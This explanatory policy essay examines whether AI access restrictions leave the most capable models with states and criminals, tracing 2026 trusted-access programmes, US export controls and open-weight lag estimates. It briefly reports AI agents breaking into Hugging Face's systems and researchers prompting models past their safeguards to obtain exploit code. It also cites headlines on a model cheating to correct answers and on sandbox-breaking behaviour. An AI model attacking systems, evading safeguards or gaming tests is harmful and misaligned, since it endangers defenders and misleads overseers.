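# Who Holds the Most Capable AI: States, Organised Crime and Unequal Access

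## The claim that only states and criminals will hold the best AI, and how to test it

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. The developer decides who may use it and on what terms. In 2026 some developers gave certain frontier models to vetted organisations and withheld them from the public, mainly for fear of cyberattacks. One objection to such restrictions is that they will leave the best AI with governments, their security services, a few large firms and organised crime, while everyone else goes without. The objection is partly a prediction about who will have the best AI, but it also includes a less obvious prediction that those who have it will gain power over everyone else.

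In the strongest form of the argument, a government or a developer decides that a model is too dangerous for general use. Law-abiding people and firms comply, while the government exempts itself on grounds of national security. Criminal organisations ignore the restriction and steal a copy, rent access under a false name, or find something nearly as good abroad. The control therefore restricts only those who were least likely to misuse the model, and leaves them facing a state and criminals that are both better equipped than they are.

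*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) came close to claiming that only states and criminals will hold the best AI. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards and licences for frontier developers. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a regulator who wants certainty must keep the public away from the model itself and offer only a narrow service built on it. That would give everyone who cares about money or power a reason to get the full model. The rich would train one, and the unscrupulous would take one by blackmail, bribery or theft. He put the price of training at about $100 million, which most governments and even the smallest company in the Fortune Global 2000 could afford. That figure weakens his case a little, because if two thousand companies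 can afford to train a model, the holders are not so few and many of them are ordinary businesses.

The argument needs three premises, each of which can fail independently: law-abiding people lack a good legal alternative, criminals get access to the best AI, and governments exempt themselves from the restrictions. Some proposed restrictions would not allow that exemption. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, defends treaties that would forbid governments as well as companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, denies that anybody wants limitless access for governments and none for individuals.

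That seems a fair description of what people propose, but the claim is about who ends up with the models, and some privilege for the state looks normal there. In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Leicht describes developers giving a model to defenders first, then to trusted customers, and to the general public perhaps only once it is no longer the best. He adds that the US government has tentatively begun to consider making this a general rule. Even Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg argues for giving superintelligence to everybody, proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training.

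### What it means to hold a model

A model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power, or compute, can run the model without its developer and can also alter it. Weights are files and easy to copy, whereas compute requires money, electricity and floor space. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but not everyone who downloads them can run the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, so a small hospital gains very little from being allowed to download it.

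Most people never touch weights at all. They send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's machines, and the developer's safeguards stand in between: refusals, filters and monitoring that block dangerous uses. Access therefore comes in four tiers:

- possession of the weights;
- use with few safeguards, which a developer may allow its own staff, a government agency or the members of a trusted-access programme (an arrangement that gives vetted organisations a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot use);
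- use with full safeguards, which is what an ordinary subscriber gets;
- no use.

One incident involved several of these tiers. In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver was an internal research model it was running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's response team first tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team finished the job on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Safeguards blocked a law-abiding defender, much as the claim predicts, but the defender got around them legally by downloading a substitute (another model or tool good enough for the task). Commey warns that this is not a controlled comparison, and nobody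 has published how often such refusals happen or how long an exemption would have taken.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users by any route, while proliferation is the diffusion of a dangerous capability to actors whom a control aims to exclude. Howard objects to any use of the word "proliferation" here, because people who copy software normally call it installing or sharing, and because the word brings nuclear weapons to mind. His objection is reasonable when a schoolteacher downloads a model. But when a ransomware gang obtains one, "sharing" omits the fact that the developer was trying to keep the model from such gangs.

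### The actors

Developers hold the models they have built, including those they have not released. Security services and militaries can buy access, demand it, or steal a foreign model. Organised crime groups have money, specialists and time. Opportunistic offenders have little of these and use what is cheap and easy to get. Defenders of ordinary systems keep hospitals, banks, town councils and shared software running, often on small budgets and without a security laboratory. The public is everyone outside these groups.

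The slogan uses one word, "criminals", for both organised groups and opportunists, which causes a good deal of confusion. A restriction that an organised group can get around may stop opportunists completely. Commey separates the two for that reason, but groups state agencies with organised crime as "sophisticated adversaries" because both have the means to look for substitutes. Judging the claim requires splitting that class again, because a security service may have the model lawfully from the first day, while a gang has to find a way to get it.

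### Two neighbouring claims

People often confuse the claim with the fear that a single government or company, or a very small group of companies, will hold the best AI alone. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a handful of private firms deciding who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. The economist Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, illustrates the fear of a single holder by recalling that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them. The fear is that one actor will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

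This fear and the claim about states and criminals are in tension. If one holder can guard its model well enough to keep every rival out, organised crime does not have it either. If copies leak easily enough to reach organised crime, an advocate of the claim has to explain why they do not also reach universities, software firms and the hospital's IT department. The claim therefore holds only if criminals can get copies that other groups outside the state cannot. That is possible, since criminals will break laws that hospitals respect, but the advocate has to show that it is the case.

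The opposite claim is that everyone has the best AI, or soon will if nobody interferes. Meta's essay offers a thought experiment in which a superintelligent lawyer gives its only owner an unfair advantage in court, even when that person is wrong on the merits, but makes justice fairer than it is now if everyone has one. Wroe replies in Open Forum that this is the gun-rights argument about good guys with guns, extended to 8.3 billion people. He notes that strategists spent careers looking for a stable nuclear balance between two players, and that nobody has shown that a balance among billions would become stable, or what damage would be done before it did.

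Even in the world Zuckerberg recommends, where everyone has AI, some would have much more of it than others. He expects people to pay for extra compute, and he expects law enforcement and the military to get more intelligence from the same models because they will have more compute to run them on.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by cause. They classify bioweapons and cyberattacks as misuse, and the concentration of power as a systemic risk, which no single actor intends. The claim about states and criminals is awkward to place in this scheme because it belongs in both categories. If it is true, a measure against misuse will fail to stop the serious misusers and will concentrate power as a side effect.

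### Where the argument comes from

People made this argument about encryption before they made it about AI. In *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*, the manual for his free email encryption program, Philip Zimmermann (1994) adapted an American slogan about guns, writing that "if privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy". He added that intelligence agencies, big arms and drug traffickers, defence contractors and oil companies had good encryption, while ordinary people mostly did not. He offered PGP as a remedy. Zimmermann's *Why I Wrote PGP* recounts that the US government gave up most of its export controls on encryption in late 1999.

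The first well-known case of withholding in AI was GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in 2019. Citing the risk of misuse, OpenAI published only a small version at first, then released larger ones in stages. By Commey's count, it released the weights of the largest version 264 days after the announcement. Later practice varied widely. Meta's Llama 3.1, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were all released with weights on the day they were announced. GPT-2 matters now as a precedent for delaying a model's release rather than withholding it permanently.

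By 2023 the dispute had moved from one company's timetable to the law, and Howard's essay was part of that later debate. A year later Zuckerberg made a similar case for open models, arguing that they keep power out of the hands of a few companies. Fortune (2025) reports that he also left himself room to stop releasing models openly if their capabilities changed enough to make openness unsafe.

### When a restriction favours the criminals

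Commey turned the old slogan into a condition that one can, at least in principle, check. Suppose a developer withholds a model. Sophisticated adversaries wait a time $T_S$ before they can use an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders wait a time $T_D$. Commey assumes that both waits are exponential, so that the chance of success in the coming month is the same however long the search has already lasted. The adversaries succeed at a rate $\lambda_S$ per year and the defenders at a rate $\lambda_D$, and the average wait is one divided by the rate. Now count the years that group $i$ spends with the capability, giving later years less weight at a discount rate $\rho$. The expected total is

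$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\rho(\lambda_i + \rho)}.$$

This total rises with $\lambda_i$, so the restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster ($\lambda_S > \lambda_D$).

Commey's illustrative values are $\lambda_S = 0.95$ (an average wait of 1.05 years), $\lambda_D = 0.70$ (1.43 years) and $\rho = 0.35$. With these values, the adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years and the defenders about 1.90. A government that has the model from the first day, which Commey's calculation leaves out, would get $1/\rho$, or about 2.86. The criminals are then only slightly ahead of the people they attack, while the government is much further ahead of both. Nobody has measured the rates, so these figures are not evidence about the real world, but they do suggest that the claim should be judged separately for states and for criminals.

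The order can also reverse. If immediate release would give group $i$ a capability worth $q_i$, then after $t$ years release has added $q_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$ to what that group could expect under restriction, where the exponential term is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. If $\lambda_S = 0.2$ for adversaries, $\lambda_D = 1.5$ for defenders, and the capability is worth 1 to each, then after one year release has added 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders, so withholding the model mostly holds back adversaries. Releasing a model that is five times as useful for attack as for defence can also help adversaries more than defenders, even when adversaries find substitutes faster.

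Opportunistic offenders are the extreme case. They hardly look for substitutes, so their rate of substitution is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full benefit. This weakens the claim as people usually put it, because a restriction that works at all denies the best AI to amateurs as well as to the middle. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many amateurs there are and how much harm each could do.

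### From unequal tools to unequal power

Nothing so far shows that holding a better model makes anyone powerful. Power asymmetry is a lasting difference in what actors can make others do, or prevent them from doing, which is distinct from a difference in tools. A locksmith can open most of the front doors in a street within minutes, and the neighbours cannot. This does not give the locksmith control over them, because a burglary would leave traces, bring the police and drive away customers. The neighbours need decent locks and a working court to be safe, not lockpicks of their own. But if the locksmith works for a landlord whom no court will restrain, the lockpicks become a means of controlling every tenant.

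In Zuckerberg's courtroom example, by contrast, a better tool leads almost directly to a win, because a trial is a contest between lawyers and the judge enforces the result. Much of the disagreement about AI and power is about which of these two cases a given use of AI resembles.

### A test in six steps

A reader can test the claim in steps, starting with facts about access and ending with policy. The first three steps follow the audit that Commey recommends for release decisions: naming the affected groups, listing the ways each could get a substitute, and estimating how much each would gain by a stated date. The lag in the second step is the time between a capability's first appearance and the date when a given group can use an equivalent.

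| Step | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| List the holders, by access tier | States and organised crime have fuller access than the public and ordinary defenders | Criminals have only what any subscriber or downloader has |
| Measure the lag | Models open to everyone trail far behind on the tasks that matter | They trail by a few months, or already do the task |
| Estimate when each excluded group catches up | Organised crime finds substitutes well before defenders do | Defenders get there first, or at about the same time |
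| Compare with history | Earlier controls bound the law-abiding and hardly slowed anyone else | Earlier controls slowed criminals too, or lapsed before anyone gained much |
| Ask what each holder gains | The model replaces something scarce, and the other side has no answer to it | The holder still lacks people, money or opportunity, or the other side can respond |
| Compare access rules | Every workable restriction hurts defenders more than attackers | Some rule delays attackers more than it delays defenders |

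The full claim is confirmed only if the first, second, third and fifth steps all support it, for both states and organised crime. If ordinary defenders can lawfully use an adequate substitute as soon as criminal gangs can, the part about criminals is false, even if the gangs would have preferred the original. If governments have better models for years and can use them against people who have no recourse, the part about states holds even if the part about criminals fails. The conclusion would then be that power is concentrating in governments and that organised crime is a separate problem. History can make an answer more or less plausible but cannot settle it, because model weights are easier to copy than centrifuges and need more hardware than an encryption program. The comparison of access rules is for deciding how to respond to the answer.

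The hardest judgement is how long a lag must be before it matters, which depends on what the holder can do in the meantime. Six months gives attackers plenty of time to exploit a hospital's unpatched server, but is short for a government trying to control a population.

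## Finding out who has access to the most capable models

The first step of the test requires a list of who has access to the most capable models. Product announcements are a poor basis for this list because they give the date a model went on sale, when some people had already been using it for months. A firm on a partner list may also not have access yet.

A better register has one line for each holder and model version. It records the access tier, the dates on which access began and ended, who decided to grant it, and how good the evidence is. Three grades of evidence are enough: a party with first-hand knowledge has confirmed the entry on the record, one side in a dispute asserts it, or a news outlet attributes it to unnamed sources. The decision-maker is easy to leave out but matters, because a water company that can use a model only for as long as a government department agrees has less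 secure access than one with an ordinary contract, even if both use the same model today.

### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave only roughly 50 organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Anthropic thought wider distribution too risky because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, run the model on their own code and fix the flaws it finds. By the start of June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

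On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in industries barely represented in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were companies or nonprofits whose software other organisations rely on. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

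Wingrove and Metz put the number of firms with access in June at about 200, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. That is the sum of the two announcements, but Anthropic had said that each new organisation must meet its security requirements before getting the model. On 2 June the 150 new organisations therefore had an invitation but not yet access, and a careful register would give each of them a later starting date.

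In April, then, the outside holders were mostly large technology companies and the maintainers of widely used software, not police forces or criminals. A town council has no prospect of joining a list that Anthropic draws up this way, although it benefits when the companies on the list fix the software it runs. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. On that estimate, Glasswing covered at most about one in a thousand of them.

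### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still in place. Because access to "Mythos 5" can mean either set of permissions, the register has to record which safeguards have been lifted for each holder.

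Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. If so, the public has had the frontier model for most purposes since June, except in a few fields. This gap in access is much smaller than the claim about states and criminals predicts. However, the figure comes from the developer. It is also an average over all sessions, so someone who repairs hospital servers may still trigger the classifiers every day, even though a novelist never will.

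Anthropic also charged for public access, at $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) going into either model and $50 per million coming out. It planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge extra until the company had enough capacity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before this release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class.

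### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has separate arrangements for security work. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, it verifies the identity of security professionals and organisations before relaxing a model's safeguards for them. It also has Daybreak, a consortium of partners for its cybersecurity model. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a report by the US news channel CNBC, likens Daybreak to Glasswing.

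OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through Daybreak. Astra therefore needs at least three lines in the register, one each for testers, Daybreak partners and subscribers.

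By November OpenAI also had a model called GPT-6 Cyber. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* carries a headline about GPT-6 Cyber's ability to find and exploit security flaws, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists GPT-6 Cyber's score on a cybersecurity benchmark. Neither source shows who may use the model. A score proves that a model exists and that its developer has run it, so the register lists OpenAI as the only certain holder of GPT-6 Cyber.

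### How the US government entered, June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on the day Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), are to build a classified benchmark, and a model that passes its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before any wider release (an earlier draft had 90). The same agencies help to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration.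 Anthropic was an obvious candidate because it was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power instead. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all customers. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

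The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Most export controls apply to anyone who exports an item on a public list, but this requirement applies only to the company that receives the letter. The department can impose it without a new rule or a period of public comment, which is how a model with users around the world could become unavailable on a Friday evening.

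The rule covers foreigners inside the United States because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export. Releasing the technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to Canada. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a company could breach the rule without anyone opening Claude, if an internal tool automatically passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5.

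*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds the legal basis for the controls doubtful. Commerce relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never used either to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

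This legal theory matters for the register because almost everyone outside the laboratories uses frontier models remotely. If the theory stands, the government can end this access by sending a letter. It has no comparable way to take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

After the episode, Anthropic gave its account of the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when tested on the same material. This is the restricted party's own account, though Anthropic added that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre had judged Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

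Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". According to Mayer Brown, this exemption covered foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. Alper, Pitas and colleagues reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

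The fullest access that each group had to the two new models changed as follows:

| Group | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | None | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
| Other Glasswing partners, including those abroad | Mythos 5 | None | None | Fable 5, with Mythos 5 still under discussion |
| General public in any country | Fable 5 | None | None | Fable 5 |

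For less than a week at the end of June, the distribution looked much as the claim predicts. Government-approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use even the version with more safeguards. The last column shows a longer-lasting change. No licence was required after 30 June, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government before it restored access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, at home and abroad.

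By the end of June, the government had also gained better access of its own. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the lifting of the controls to security commitments by Anthropic. When a model advances capabilities that matter for national security, Anthropic will give designated government partners early access to it and its safeguards, and will supply staff and computing power to help them test it. Anthropic describes part of this as a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing.

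### Who chooses the trusted partners

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, quotes the company's statement that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Wingrove and Metz describe the same partners as approved by the government, which would mean OpenAI needed officials' consent to give them access. OpenAI's statement shows only that it gave officials the partners' names, which it could have done while still choosing the partners itself.

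On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organisations could use the latest frontier models. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had decided this themselves. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases by private companies. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, a Romanian summary of the report, adds that, according to the official, companies take part in government testing voluntarily and decide when and how widely to release their models.

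The denial and the report can both be mostly true, because the official was talking about releases and the two sources were talking about who gets a model before its release. A developer might be free to put a model on sale in September and still have little choice about which twenty firms try it in August. Public evidence shows that the government has influence over the lists of firms that get access. Under the June order, agencies help to choose partners, Lutnick's letter limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 when officials asked. The only evidence that the government has a standing power to remove a company from the lists is the word of CNBC's two sources.

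In the week of the CNBC report, the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a programme that works with private companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities. One of CNBC's sources predicted, when the programme was only a few days old, that it would put the White House in charge of deciding which organisations may test or use the newest models.

The administration says that on 1 August it finished its framework for reviewing models, but it did not publish the text. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain it. The group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what law it rests on. Allen (2026) writes for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them. That claim goes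 further than CNBC's sources did, and Allen makes it as a litigant. His point about secrecy is better supported. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership of the list one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and describes widespread confusion about it. As of December 2026, there is no sign of published criteria for membership or of any way to appeal against exclusion. An excluded software firm cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement, competes with a favoured company or was overlooked. Without published criteria or a list of members, outsiders cannot show whether the selection is political.

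On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord, including Anthropic and OpenAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists milestones for how the companies supervise their models: an external auditor by 31 December, and by 31 January 2027 minimum standards for internal controls and a first meeting of an independent board committee. None of the milestones covers who gets early access.

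### The register in December 2026

Anthropic's own vetting became more open over the same months. In September, Fable 5.1 was on general sale while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that security teams could later apply for advanced cyber functions on several models, including the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Since 9 November, any organisation doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research has been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that anyone on a Claude Enterprise plan can also use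 Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, without going through the cyber programme.

For Anthropic's models the register now reads:

| Holder | Fullest access | Since | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights, with any safeguards it chooses | Before each release | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| US government testers | Use before release, including tests of safeguards | Weeks before 9 June for Fable 5 | Confirmed by Anthropic |
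| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Use before release | Before 9 June and again before 9 November | Confirmed by Anthropic; Help Net Security |
| First Glasswing partners | Few cyber safeguards | Early April, with a break in June | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| Other vetted security and biology organisations | Few safeguards in their own field | June onwards, case by case | Confirmed by Anthropic |
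| Claude Enterprise customers | Mythos 5.2 inside one scanning product | November | Help Net Security |
| Paying public | Full safeguards | 9 June, with a break until 1 July | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| Organised crime and opportunistic offenders | No lawful access beyond the public's | Same as the public | Anything more needs evidence of theft or fraud |

The table supports the part of the claim about states, because two governments had these models before the public did and one of them could switch the models off for everyone else. If the NSA confirmed press reports that it uses Mythos, that would add another line to the table. The companies in the middle of the table fit the claim less well. They are neither states nor criminals, and their number has grown since April. A hospital's security contractor can now apply through a form that did not exist in the spring, although the application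 can be rejected and the form provides no way to appeal.

The last line is the weakest, because no developer keeps a record of which customers are criminals. People gained unauthorised access to Mythos in 2026, so keeping the line as it is would require evidence of how often this happens and who does it.

Safeguards on the public version have also changed. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer blocks on cybersecurity requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and said the protection was as robust as before. Subscribers who do routine security work have therefore gained some access without changing tier, which a register that recorded only the tier would not show.

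The American testers have been releasing less information. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If they are right, the body that tests the models would no longer be independent of the officials who have a say in the partner lists, and the government's register entry would need changing.

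### Common errors in such a register

The most common error is to treat the public release date as the date of first access. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. By then the US government and the UK institute had been testing its safeguards, and the payments company Stripe had tried it on 50 million lines of code. For security work, the Glasswing partners were about two months ahead of the public. They had been using Mythos Preview since April, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 comparable to that model or only somewhat stronger. Comparing the release dates of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 misses this lead, because the public and the partners got the same model on the same day. Most of the public still has no access to the security functions.

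Models used only inside a company are harder to detect. Outsiders learnt of the internal OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack because something went wrong, but companies also mention internal use when it goes well. Anthropic announced in June that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and in November that its engineers had used the 5.2 models before release for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such announcements rarely include the date when staff first had access, so that date can only be recorded as "no later than" the date of the event.

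Anonymously sourced reports are worth including if they are labelled. On 30 June Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that the export controls were ending, and Anthropic confirmed it within hours. The entry should have changed from "reported" to "confirmed" that evening. CNBC's July report still rests on two people and has had no such confirmation, but repetition by other outlets has made it look stronger. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the claim properly in the text, but its headline states it as fact. Income Magazine's summary wrongly places GPT-5.6 inside Daybreak, although CNBC had described them separately.

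Even the length of the June shutdown varies between accounts. Fortune reports that access returned two weeks after the controls began, while The Next Web reports a freeze of roughly three weeks. Mayer Brown says Lutnick's two letters were one week apart, but dates them 12 and 26 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* says the directive took effect on 12 June and ended on 30 June, 18 days later. The shutdown was so short that an error of a few days is a large part of it.

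## Measuring how far everyone else is behind

A hospital that cannot get Mythos 5 loses little if a model it can download does the same job. The second step of the test depends on how far that alternative trails the frontier.

To measure a lag, an analyst chooses a capability and compares the date when any model first had it with the date when it first appeared in a model that the excluded group can use. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a simple version of this method, based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. GPT-5.4, a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights), had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so that was the lag. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed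 model, Fable 5, had scored 60.

The measured lag depends on which release the analyst counts from. In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, programs that break into a system through a software flaw, without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that Z.ai's next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, can do this too. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four to five months after the Mythos Preview announcement. Counting from June, when Fable 5 was released to the public, the lag is only two to three months.

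The lag is longer for cyberattacks with many dependent stages. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks of this kind, and the model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) says that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which puts the lag at roughly eight months.

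The end date depends on who is excluded. For a criminal who wants exploits, Fable 5 does not count as an equivalent because its classifiers block such requests, but GLM-5.3 does, since simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this finding.

### The estimates

Most careful measurements come from three organisations: the research group Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's estimates since 2025, including one for cybersecurity by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI tests several fields, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a separate figure for cybersecurity, the only field in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are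 Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Published | Tester | What the tester compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall | 6 months |
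| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6–7 months |

The leading open-weight models of 2026 are nearly all Chinese, so these figures also roughly estimate how far China is behind. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the best American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says six to seven months. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that commentators keep announcing that China is catching up, although a year of evaluations has consistently found its models behind.

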